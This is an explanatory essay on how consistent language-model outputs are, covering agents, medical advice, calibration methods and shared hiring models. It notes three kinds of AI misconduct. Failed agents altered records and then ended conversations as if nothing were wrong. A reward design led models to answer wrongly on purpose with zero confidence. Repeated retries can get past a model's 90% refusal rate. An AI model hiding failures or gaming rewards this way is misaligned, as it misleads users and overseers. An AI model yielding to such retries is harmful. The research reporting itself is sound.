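Kimi-K3's advantage would be hard to use in a real office. Li and colleagues examined nearly 80,000 failed attempts by 12 models and found that in 81%, the agent had changed at least one record and then ended the conversation normally. A customer would often have seen no sign of a problem and had no reason to retry. Outside the test, a second attempt would also start from records that the first had altered.

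Rabanser and colleagues measured consistency separately from accuracy. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its runs of a task, the task scores (2p − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. System A would score 0.64 and System B would score 1. The researchers ran each task only five times, which raises the scores slightly. An agent that succeeded at random half the time would average 0.2 instead of 0.

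They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them. Accuracy rose substantially over the two years, but consistency improved little. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can attempt a task in more ways. *Agent*, Princeton HAL's results page for GPT-5.5, lists an accuracy of 62.8% and a consistency of 0.61 on one set of tasks, and 79.5% and 0.84 on the other. These consistency figures also reflect how similar the agent's actions and costs were from run to run.

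Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfect model would not need a separate measure of consistency, since it would solve every task every time, but they point out that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks. Harder tasks can also make a model inconsistent again. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026), the gap between the share of tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at least once and the share it solved every time widened from 9 to 27 percentage points when the tasks were compound.

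Some inconsistency comes from unclear instructions. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) studied agents that operate a desktop computer by clicking and typing. An agent built on GPT-5 solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten runs, but only about 36% in all ten. The researchers suspected that vague instructions let agents interpret a task differently each time, so they rewrote the instructions to state what counted as success. The GPT-5 agent then solved 58% of tasks in three out of three runs, up from 45%.

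The researchers could see the scoring program when they wrote the new instructions, so an ordinary user might gain less. Still, the result suggests a limit to what narrowing can do. An agent that always interpreted a vague request the same way would be consistently wrong for some users. Asking users what they meant would help more.

### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical output

On commercial services that still allow a temperature of zero, the same prompt often produces different text from one run to the next, even though the software always picks the most probable token at that setting. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of this variation to how busy the server is.

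Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. Typical software computes (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, because rounding the first sum drops the 0.1, but computes 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds numbers. The probabilities for one user's prompt therefore shift very slightly with the number of other people using the service. When two tokens are almost equally probable, this shift can change which one is more probable, and the model then builds the rest of its answer on a different token.

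In the company's test, a large Qwen model answered the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the engineers made sure the computation always added numbers in the same order, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, this change increased the running time from 26 seconds to 42. Only the server's operator can make the change.

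Small differences like these can lead an agent to take different actions. In *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026), an agent attempted the same 100 tasks twice at temperature zero. It solved 88 the first time and 91 the second, but the outcome changed on 15 tasks. Six went from solved to failed, and nine went from failed to solved.

Removing the randomness doesn't necessarily make an agent more reliable. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran three smaller open models at temperature zero with the order of the additions fixed. The share of tasks solved in all three runs rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for one model and from 15.2% to 20.5% for another, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for the third. All three still solved some tasks in only some of the runs, because small changes on the screen can also change what an agent does.

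### Repeated and reworded medical questions

A patient sees a single answer, not a model's average performance. Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, give this as a reason to ask chatbots the same question more than once. They wrote or collected 150 patient questions about breathing problems, a third of them describing emergencies. In July 2026 they asked three chatbots each question twice, about ten days apart, in new conversations. Two respiratory physicians graded the 900 answers without knowing which chatbot or round each came from.

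ChatGPT-5.5 gave clinically consistent answers to 94.0% of the 150 questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash to 89.3% and Grok 4.1 to 84.7%. Even ChatGPT-5.5 changed its advice in a clinically important way on 9 questions. The researchers say the companies could have updated their systems between rounds, so chance may not explain all the changes.

In this study the most consistent chatbot was also the safest. In the first round, ChatGPT-5.5 recommended care that was not urgent enough for 8% of the emergencies (4 of 50), compared with 16% for Gemini and 22% for Grok. But repeating the same advice every time would not make that advice any safer for the patients in those four emergencies.

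More consistent advice isn't always better advice. *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology* (2026) covers treatment advice for 107 patients with cancers of the liver, pancreas or bile ducts. The researchers submitted each case to several models four times. Gemini 3 Pro's later answers differed from its first in 12.8% of cases on average, compared with 30.2% for GPT-4o. But GPT-4o agreed with the hospital's specialist team slightly more often, in 78 cases compared with 72. A difference of six cases is too small to show that GPT-4o gave better advice, but it clearly wasn't far behind, despite being less consistent.

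*Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) tested small open models on reworded clinical questions. Gemma 2 was the most consistent model and also the least accurate, with 33.0% to 43.5% of its answers correct. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026), more consistent models were also more prone to a set of known medical mistakes, even after the researchers allowed for differences in medical knowledge. Within a single model, consistency did not predict which topics the model would get wrong, so a patient can't use it to decide which answers to distrust.

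Lowering the temperature of a single model can make it give the same wrong answer every time. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025), a medical version of Llama 3 repeatedly answered 1,273 multiple-choice exam questions. The table shows how its answers changed when the researchers lowered the temperature from 0.7 to 0.3.

| Temperature | Consistently right | Consistently wrong | Inconsistent | Average accuracy |
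|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 47% | 13% | 40% | 70% |
| 0.3 | 66% | 23% | 12% | 72% |

(Rounding makes the last row add up to 101%.) The model is barely more accurate at the lower temperature, though it looks much more dependable. Among the questions it sometimes got wrong at the higher temperature, it now gets many right every time and others wrong every time. Asking again no longer gives any hint of doubt about those wrong answers.

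Repeating a question word for word also misses changes in advice caused by how a patient describes the problem. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* describes a test of OpenAI's consumer health tool on 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 versions. The tool recommended care that was not urgent enough for 52% of the emergencies. When the description of a borderline case included friends or relatives playing down the symptoms, the tool's advice was much more likely to change (odds ratio 11.7, 95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6), mostly towards less urgent care. Patients would benefit from a model that gave the same advice whatever friends or relatives thought, as long as it still responded to new symptoms.

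### Refusing the same request every time

Consistency also matters when a model should decline a request. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports repeated tests of refusals by a small Llama 3.1 model. At temperature zero, a single test matched the verdict from five runs 98.7% of the time. That rate fell to 92.8% at a temperature of 0.7 and 90.3% at 1.0. These figures slightly overstate the agreement because the single test was one of the five. A developer who tests each request once may record a refusal that the model doesn't always repeat.

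Retrying can help someone who makes a harmful request. If a model refuses the request 90% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance that it complies at least once in eight attempts is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. Narrowing the model's answers towards refusal prevents this, but it also harms users whose harmless questions the model usually refuses by mistake, because they can no longer get an answer by asking again.

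## Factual questions: when repeated answers stop showing doubt

A factual question has one right answer, but the person asking usually can't check it. Asking again can help. Suppose a user asks a model ten times what year a bridge opened. Six answers give 1932, two give 1931, and 1930 and 1933 come up once each. The user can tell from the disagreement that 1932 may be wrong. If answers with this much agreement are right 60% of the time, the share of samples that agree also accurately measures how likely the answer is to be right. After narrowing, the model might answer 1932 all ten times. It would still be right about such questions only 60% of the time, but the user would no longer see any sign of doubt.

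Disagreement among samples is most useful as a warning when some questions are harder than others. Suppose a user asks 100 questions. On 50 of them, nine out of ten samples agree, and the most common answer is right 90% of the time. On the other 50, only three out of ten agree, and the most common answer is right 30% of the time. A user who accepts the answers with high agreement and looks up the rest accepts 50 answers, of which 45 are right. If narrowing makes all ten samples agree on every question without changing the most common answer, accuracy is still 60%, but the user must either accept 40 wrong answers or look up all 100.

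### Measuring confidence from repeated answers

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. To measure calibration error, researchers usually sort answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers. For the 100 questions, the error is 0 before narrowing and 0.40 after.

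A model can have a low calibration error even if its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence on every question is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help anyone choose which answers to check. Researchers therefore also use the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. In the example, the AUROC falls from 0.81 to 0.50.

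Both measures need a way to recognize that "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. Semantic entropy, best known from a 2024 paper in Nature by Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, uses another model to group samples by meaning, then applies the entropy formula from the first section to each group's share of the samples. For the bridge, the shares of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 have an entropy of 1.09 and an effective number of about 3. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses the inverse of the effective number as a confidence score, here 0.34. The share of the largest group gives 0.60 for the same ten answers, so confidence figures from different studies aren't always comparable. If all ten answers agree, both scores are 1.

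### Why predicting text can produce calibrated answers

OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 had lost the base model's good calibration on multiple-choice questions, as measured by the probabilities of single answer letters. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) studied free-text answers grouped by meaning and proposed an explanation for why base models are calibrated on these too.

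Pretraining penalizes a model by −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the text that actually followed. Suppose that on some set of questions, a model puts a probability of 0.7 on its favourite answer, in all its wordings, and that answer is right 60% of the time. The part of the average penalty that depends on this choice is

−(0.6 ln 0.7 + 0.4 ln 0.3) ≈ 0.696

If the model lowered the 0.7 to 0.6, the penalty would fall to 0.673. An overconfident model can therefore reduce its penalty with a simple adjustment, and pretraining tends to make such adjustments. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model's grouped answers are perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce the penalty.

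The adjustment has to be easy to learn, though. A model that makes "Paris" answers less likely must change its probabilities from the first token. To do that, it has to predict how its own answers would be distributed before it has written any of them. It doesn't need to know which answer is right. The researchers have only partial proofs for this step and for the assumption that pretraining finds every easy improvement, so they tested the explanation through three predictions:

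- Base models that answer directly should be calibrated.
- Preference training and reinforcement learning can break calibration, because they optimize a reward instead of the pretraining penalty.
- Step-by-step reasoning can also break it, because a model often can't predict its final answer before it has worked through the problem.

The researchers tested Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from two mathematics datasets (GSM8K and the harder OpenMathInstruct) and two general knowledge datasets (TriviaQA and SimpleQA). They asked for a word or phrase, a full sentence or, in mathematics, step-by-step reasoning. They drew 50 responses to each question at a temperature of 1 and used the share of responses in the largest group as the model's confidence. The table summarizes more than 650 such tests.

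| | Direct answers | Step-by-step reasoning in mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | Nearly all well calibrated | Underconfident |
| Post-trained models | Many miscalibrated, usually overconfident | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct |

Even base models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated when they answered directly, and more accurate base models were no better calibrated. Among three versions of one Mistral model, the base version and the version trained by imitation were fairly well calibrated. Calibration was much worse in the version trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of preference training that learns from pairs of responses without a separate reward model. This pattern fits the explanation, because imitation uses the same kind of penalty as pretraining.

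To test the explanation more directly, the researchers trained small add-ons to predict the distribution of a model's final answers from the question alone. When an add-on could learn to do this easily, the original model tended to be well calibrated.

Narrowing would improve calibration in one of these cases. When base models reasoned step by step on GSM8K, the most common final answer was almost always right, but it was often only slightly more common than the others, so the disagreement suggested more doubt than was justified. Putting more probability on that answer would make single attempts more accurate and bring the model's confidence in it closer to how often it is right.

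The explanation doesn't extend to questions about common misconceptions. Nakkiran and colleagues note that it depends on the questions resembling the training data, which TruthfulQA's questions don't. Majority voting lowered accuracy on that test even for a base model, so agreement among answers there can be misleading without post-training.

### How often all the answers agree

Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, asked a post-trained Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters 790 TruthfulQA questions, ten times each. On 40% of the questions, all ten answers fell into a single group. Semantic entropy necessarily had an AUROC of 0.50 on these questions, because they all had the same score. Across all 790 questions its AUROC was 0.55, so agreement among the answers did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

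A single repeated answer does no harm when it is right, but in Liu's test a judging model marked only about 55% of the tested model's answers as correct.

The share of questions with a single group varied widely between models. The table gives Liu's results on the first 200 questions.

| Model family | Base model | After imitation | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 1.0% | – | 28.5% |
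| Llama 3.2 3B | – | – | 5.5% |
| Zephyr 7B (from Mistral) | 0.0% | 1.5% | 4.0% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | – | – | 1.0% |
| Tulu 3 8B (from Llama 3.1) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% |

Zephyr and Tulu 3 were both trained with DPO, so the method alone doesn't determine how much a model's repeated answers still differ. Their developers used different preference data, and Tulu 3 was also trained with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Liu found that Zephyr's answers all agreed on only 4% of questions, yet Nakkiran and colleagues found poor calibration after DPO on the same Mistral base model. The two tests used different questions, but their results suggest that a model's confidence can become misleading long before all its answers agree.

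The percentages also depend heavily on what counts as the same answer. Liu's main method merges two answers if they share enough pairs of adjacent characters. When Liu compared vectors representing meaning instead, the share for the full test rose from 40% to 79%. For Mistral 7B Instruct, it rose from 1% of 200 questions to 78% of 50, and to 92% with vectors from a different model. The two vector models' counts of groups per question had a correlation of only 0.03. Liu treats this as independent confirmation of the overall result, but it could also mean that at least one of the models groups answers badly. Under a stricter method, which merges two answers only if each implies the other, the Qwen model's answers formed a single group on only 6% to 9% of the 200 questions.

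The share also depends on answer length. The main test cut answers off at 40 tokens. In a smaller test with 50 questions, raising the limit to 200 reduced the share from 32% to 8%. Liu worked alone, using compressed models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and notes that the result is unconfirmed for large commercial models. The rise from 1.0% to 28.5% in the Qwen family is better evidence than the 40% figure, because both versions had the same compression and grouping method.

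In a much larger study, *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) collected 685,000 responses to science and mathematics questions from up to 20 open models. They measured how many of ten long answers reached the same conclusion. This agreement remained well calibrated in post-trained and reasoning models, although Nakkiran and colleagues had found that both post-training and step-by-step reasoning could break calibration.

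The difference comes partly from the tasks. A model that reasons for a thousand tokens can reason differently each time, and faulty reasoning often leads to a different answer. A short answer about a popular myth leaves less room for variation. Müller and colleagues also used the correlation between confidence and accuracy as one summary of their results, and this can be high even if a model is underconfident throughout. They warn that agreement between answers is unreliable when a model keeps making the same mistake, but they saw no sign of this as a general problem on their tasks.

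### Stating doubt in words

Losing the variation between a model's answers matters less if the model can provide a confidence score. A score next to an answer is also visible to people who would never ask the same question ten times.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 commercial models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state a probability of being right. They scored the results with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Guessing among four options with 25% confidence scores 0.1875, and lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the models did worse than guessing, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

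The volunteer was right on 70.5% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on 82.7%, yet their Brier scores were almost equal. Since the Brier score also rewards accuracy, the volunteer must have been better at recognizing doubtful answers.

A model whose stated confidence matches its accuracy on one task may be overconfident on another. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), a test of question-answering agents, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 123 answers with at least 90% confidence. Its average confidence in them was 98.5%, but only 82.9% were right. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), the same model's average confidence was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues found that a version of GPT-5.6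 Sol was highly overconfident on 87 open conjectures in geometry, though it tended to give higher probabilities to the problems it went on to solve.

The open models that Müller and colleagues tested did worse. Most gave the same few high numbers whether they were right or wrong. The review *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that prompting alone does not consistently remove overconfidence.

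### Reading doubt from token probabilities

A model's token probabilities can also indicate doubt, and they require only one response. On the questions where all ten of Liu's samples agreed, token probabilities still separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.60. On GSM8K their AUROC was 0.72, but response length predicted errors better (0.85).

A model's next-token probabilities can still show uncertainty when its repeated answers agree. Liu measured the average next-token entropy in the Zephyr family and found that it fell from 1.18 in the base model to 0.78 after DPO, so much of the uncertainty between tokens remained. But entropy can also come from different ways of wording the same fact, which probably limits how much it can show about doubt over the fact itself.

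Post-training can also distort token probabilities. Müller and colleagues found that many post-trained models put nearly all the probability on one answer letter, whether or not it was right. Among reasoning models, gpt-oss and Magistral showed the same pattern, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 mostly kept their probabilities spread out. Developers can rescale scores that are too high, which cut the calibration error in Liu's study from 0.18 to 0.02. But rescaling can't separate right answers from wrong ones if their scores are nearly identical.

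One signal of a model's confidence can't simply replace another. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026), a Qwen model's stated confidence rose with its token probabilities in 15 of 16 settings, but stated confidence was generally less closely related to a measure of entropy. Many commercial services don't reveal token probabilities, so developers have to rely on stated confidence or repeated samples.

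### Training a model to report its confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained stated confidence directly. Under a reward for correctness alone, a lucky guess earns as much as knowledge. Their method, RLCR, has the model state a confidence q and subtracts the squared error from the usual reward of 1 or 0, so a right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

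p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

This is highest when q = p, where it equals p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its true chance of being right.

Putting too much weight on the confidence part of the reward can encourage the model to answer wrongly on purpose. If the developer doubles that weight, the best expected reward becomes 2p² − p, which is −0.08 for a hard question with p = 0.4. The model does better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which earns 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that this can happen on practical datasets, and worked out which rewards prevent it.

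Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on HotpotQA, where each question comes with several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model couldn't always find the answer. Calibration error was 0.37 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.03 after RLCR, while accuracy was nearly the same (63.0% and 62.1%). On six datasets it wasn't trained on, the RLCR model's stated confidence was far less accurate, with an error of 0.21, though this was still much better than ordinary reinforcement learning (0.46) or the base model (0.40).

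### Whether repeated samples are still useful

Yu and colleagues trained how much a model's answers vary, instead of training it to state its confidence as a number. Their method rewards a right answer for agreeing with the model's other answers to the same question and a wrong answer for differing from them. This narrows the range of answers where the model is right and widens it where the model is wrong, so disagreement again suggests that an answer may be wrong. They compared the method with RLCR and with Rewarding Doubt, another method that trains stated confidence. The table gives the average calibration error on four sets of factual questions, with the AUROC in brackets.

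| Training | Source of confidence | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | Agreement among samples | 0.17 (0.75) | 0.26 (0.79) | 0.20 (0.74) |
| Reward for correctness only | Agreement among samples | 0.19 (0.77) | 0.26 (0.78) | 0.21 (0.75) |
| RLCR | Stated | 0.16 (0.70) | 0.20 (0.70) | 0.18 (0.68) |
| Rewarding Doubt | Stated | 0.20 (0.78) | 0.12 (0.76) | 0.13 (0.80) |
| Yu and colleagues' method | Agreement among samples | 0.11 (0.83) | 0.11 (0.87) | 0.13 (0.80) |

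In these results, sampling is still useful even when a model has been trained to state its confidence. Without added training, agreement among samples had a larger calibration error than RLCR but separated right answers from wrong ones better. With training designed for it, agreement did best on both measures for Llama and Qwen, and about as well as Rewarding Doubt for Mistral. The method needs several responses per question and can lower accuracy somewhat. On HotpotQA, the Llama model was right 27.0% of the time, compared with 30.8% when the reward was for correctness only.

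For someone who wants a single response, the model's stated confidence is the practical way to gauge doubt, provided that a developer has tested it on similar questions. A developer who can generate several responses can weight each one's vote by its stated confidence, which Damani and colleagues found improved accuracy.

Rewording the question can also bring back some disagreement among a model's answers. In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that answers to several wordings of a question predicted errors better than the same number of answers to one wording. Rewording may help less when training has made a model's answers consistent across wordings, as Samanta and colleagues saw with random choices.

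None of these methods is reliable when a model has learned a popular mistake. When Liu had the Qwen model judge its own TruthfulQA answers, it marked 89.7% of them as true, although only 41.9% were correct. Its judgments were worse than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.43). A user can catch such a mistake only by checking the answer against another source.

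## Hiring: one model judging applicants for many employers

An applicant's chances shouldn't depend on which run of a program scored the CV. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) reports a test in which several models scored the same 572 CVs seven times. The shortlist changed by up to 18% between runs for GPT-6.1 Sol and up to 30% for GPT-6 Luna, partly because their coarse scores produced ties at the cut-off. Neither model's temperature can be lowered while reasoning is switched on.

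In *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), all four language models tested picked the stronger of two résumés more often when it appeared second. The cutoff score that best matched each model's own shortlisting decisions ranged from 53 to 73 out of 100, so an applicant who scored 60 could be shortlisted by one model and rejected by another.

A single employer has good reason to remove variation in how a model judges applicants, because similar applicants should get similar treatment. But if many employers use the same consistent model, an applicant whom it wrongly rejects for one employer will be rejected by the others too.

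### When employers make the same mistakes

Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 20% of qualified applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same qualified applicant is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If they share one model, all ten reject the same 20%. The average error rate is the same in both cases, so an employer that checks only its own decisions can't tell the difference.

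Even a partial overlap in employers' errors makes it more likely that all of them reject the same qualified applicant. Suppose a fifth of qualified applicants have unusual CVs, and each of ten employers rejects those applicants 60% of the time and the rest 10% of the time. The average error rate is still 20%, but about one qualified applicant in 830 is now rejected by all ten.

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measures this by dividing the observed share of people whom every decision-maker fails by the share expected if failures were independent. The ratio is 1 for independent employers, about 12,000 in the example with unusual CVs, and nearly 2 million for the shared model.

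They also tested whether models built from the same parts fail the same people. On credit and census data, models trained on the same records generally had higher ratios than models trained on separate samples, even though error rates were nearly identical. In the census data, the ratios were higher for individuals than for racial groups, so a check that compares only groups could miss the problem. Sharing a large pretrained model had mixed effects. Image classifiers trained from scratch failed on the same pictures more often than classifiers built on one shared model.

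A shared model can also make employers' choices worse overall, even if it is more accurate than any of their recruiters. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) for two employers who hire one person each. The employers choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. Each can rely on its own recruiter or on a program that gives both employers the same ranking.

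Suppose three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 to either employer. In one of the models that Kleinberg and Raghavan use, each pair of candidates in the wrong order divides a ranking's probability by a constant factor. If that factor is 2 for recruiters and 2.15 for the program, a recruiter ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time and the program 59%. The table gives the average value of the person an employer hires.

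| This employer uses | Other employer uses a recruiter | Other employer uses the program |
|---|---|---|
| Its own recruiter | 1.241 | 1.230 |
| The shared program | 1.272 | 1.233 |

Each employer does better by switching to the program, whatever the other does. But when both switch, each gets 1.233, less than the 1.241 they got with two recruiters. The employer that hires second now takes the runner-up from the same flawed ranking, whereas a second recruiter might have noticed a strong candidate whom the first one missed. The best candidate goes unhired 12.9% of the time when both employers use the program, compared with 11.6% when both use recruiters.

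The loss in this example is less than 1%. Kleinberg and Raghavan give one case with a loss of about 4% and another, with three employers, where the average value falls only from 0.552 to 0.551. Under a different standard model of ranking errors, sharing has no effect, and a program that is much more accurate than the recruiters leaves both employers better off. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) gives an upper limit on the possible loss in a similar market and concludes that the risk to overall welfare does not seem grave. On this evidence, lower average quality is a weaker objection to shared models than the repeated rejection of the same people.

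### Whether different language models reject different people

Employers could avoid sharing a model by buying from different companies, but this helps only if the models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 71 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first set and 60% on the second. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched 13% and 33% of the time. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

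The researchers then had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, and simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 employers chose at random, 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all employers used the same model, 75% would get none, because every employer would interview the same quarter. Using different models therefore leaves far fewer applicants without an interview than using one model, but far more than independent decisions would. Some of the 20% may have been unsuitable, since this calculation ignores how well applicants fit the job.

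Models can also disagree often. In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), three language models gave different final judgments on 39% of résumés.

Post-training makes models agree more about whom to hire. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) compared the base and post-trained versions of ten open models. They gave each model a vacancy and two invented applicants and asked it to choose one to call back. They varied one applicant's name and graduation date to suggest different races, genders and ages, and repeated each choice 20 times. They counted that applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the other applicant more than half the time. The share of applicants excluded rose from 5.6% with the base models to 17.3% with the post-trained ones.

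One of the two applicants always loses, so ten models that agreed perfectly would exclude about half of them, while ten with independent, evenly split preferences would exclude about 1%. The rise to 17.3% therefore reflects more agreement between models and doesn't show that fewer people would find work. Most of the increase probably came from agreement about qualifications. Skills, degrees and job titles explained 16.5% of the variation in the post-trained models' choices, compared with 9.3% for the base models.

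However, post-trained models were also 3.6% less likely than their base versions to choose older applicants. The post-trained models excluded 20.1% of the older group and 14.5% of the younger one. In one model family, where the researchers could examine each training stage separately, imitation training increased the age bias but also brought the largest improvement in choosing applicants by their qualifications. Employers would welcome that improvement, but if many of them used the same model, older applicants would face the same bias at each one.

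### Evidence from real applications

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines 4.2 million real applications to 156 employers. All the employers used pymetrics, a company whose models score applicants on how they play a set of online games. The pymetrics models are not language models, but the data show what happens when one vendor screens for many employers. On average, 41.8% of applications got a negative recommendation.

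Among people who applied for four positions, the models recommended rejecting 10% from all four. That share would be about 3% if each application had an independent 41.8% chance of rejection. Among people who applied for ten positions, the models recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, compared with about 0.02% if the decisions were independent. Part of the reason is that pymetrics stores an applicant's game results for 330 days, so one bad session can affect many applications. In a simulation with a wider choice of positions, applicants had to apply for 25 to bring the risk of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent. No applicant in the simulation was rejected by every model.

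For comparison, the researchers used an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, applicants were rejected by every employer about as often as would be expected if employers decided independently. The comparison probably overstates the effect of sharing a vendor, because the fictitious applicants were designed to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, and weaker ones would be rejected more often even by independent employers. The researchers had no measure of ability, so they could not separate its effect from that of the shared vendor.

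### What changes when the number of jobs is fixed

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, object that counting rejections ignores how employers fill jobs. An employer whose first choice has taken another job hires the next person on its list. So if 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten end up without one whether or not the employers share a model, though sharing a model changes which ten.

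A second simulation by Kim and colleagues supports part of this argument. It had 60 applicants and 30 jobs, and every job went to someone. When all employers used the same model, successful applicants got jobs they liked better, because those with one offer tended to have several to choose from. People who couldn't apply widely were also at less of a disadvantage, since submitting 30 applications instead of one roughly doubled the chance of getting a job under a shared model but multiplied it by seven when employers chose at random. Employers did worse with a shared model than with different models because they missed more of the best applicants.

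The remaining worry is that the same people might be rejected every time. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a decent model's rankings would change as people gain experience and credentials. They are more convinced by the objection that a shared model's mistakes may never be discovered. If it undervalues a certain kind of applicant, no employer hires one, so there is never any evidence to correct the mistake. In their simulations, separate groups that learned only from their own choices identified the better of two options more often than one group that pooled its information.

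### Deciding borderline cases by lottery

In *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) propose that employers leave some decisions to chance. They rely on the philosopher John Broome, who holds that people can have a claim to a scarce good because they need or deserve it. If two people have equal claims, always choosing the same one ignores the other's claim. Broome thinks someone with a slightly weaker claim should still have some chance, so he favours a lottery weighted by the strength of the claims. Jain and colleagues add that scores are uncertain, so a small difference between two applicants' scores may mean nothing.

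They also describe a limited lottery that uses chance only near the cut-off. Suppose 80 people apply to ten employers, each offering 20 interviews, and all the employers use the same ranking. Without a lottery, the same 60 people never get an interview. In the limited lottery, each employer interviews the top 10 and draws the other 10 from the next 20 people. If those 20 have equal chances, each has a 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%, chance of missing out at all ten employers, so the number of people without any interview falls from 60 to about 50.

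The employers must hold separate draws. If their vendor draws once and sends every employer the same result, 60 people still get nothing. The lottery also doesn't help qualified applicants whom the model ranks near the bottom. To reach some of these people, Jain and colleagues suggest training several versions of the model on different samples of the data. An applicant then gets a chance if at least one version ranks them above the cut-off.

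A lottery loses some accuracy because it sometimes passes over the applicant with the better score. In one set of simulations, giving up 2% of the expected benefit reduced the share of people rejected everywhere by more than 20%. Jain and colleagues also used Swiss records to simulate which unemployed people should get help, aiming to reach those who would otherwise stay out of work for at least a year. Drawing lots for half the places, near the cut-off, lowered the share of places that went to the intended group by only about 0.8%. The loss is small because the model could barely separate the people near the cut-off. It would be much larger if the lottery included everyone, and the philosopher Brad Hooker objects that choosing someone with a very weak claim over someone with a very strong one is itself unfair. A lottery limited to people near the cut-off largely avoids this objection.

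Hedden and Raghavan doubt that fairness requires a lottery when applicants have unequal claims to a job, since it might require hiring the person with the strongest claim. They add that a lottery with the wrong odds can be less fair than no lottery. If two applicants deserve chances of 90% and 10%, always choosing the first is closer to those odds than tossing a coin.

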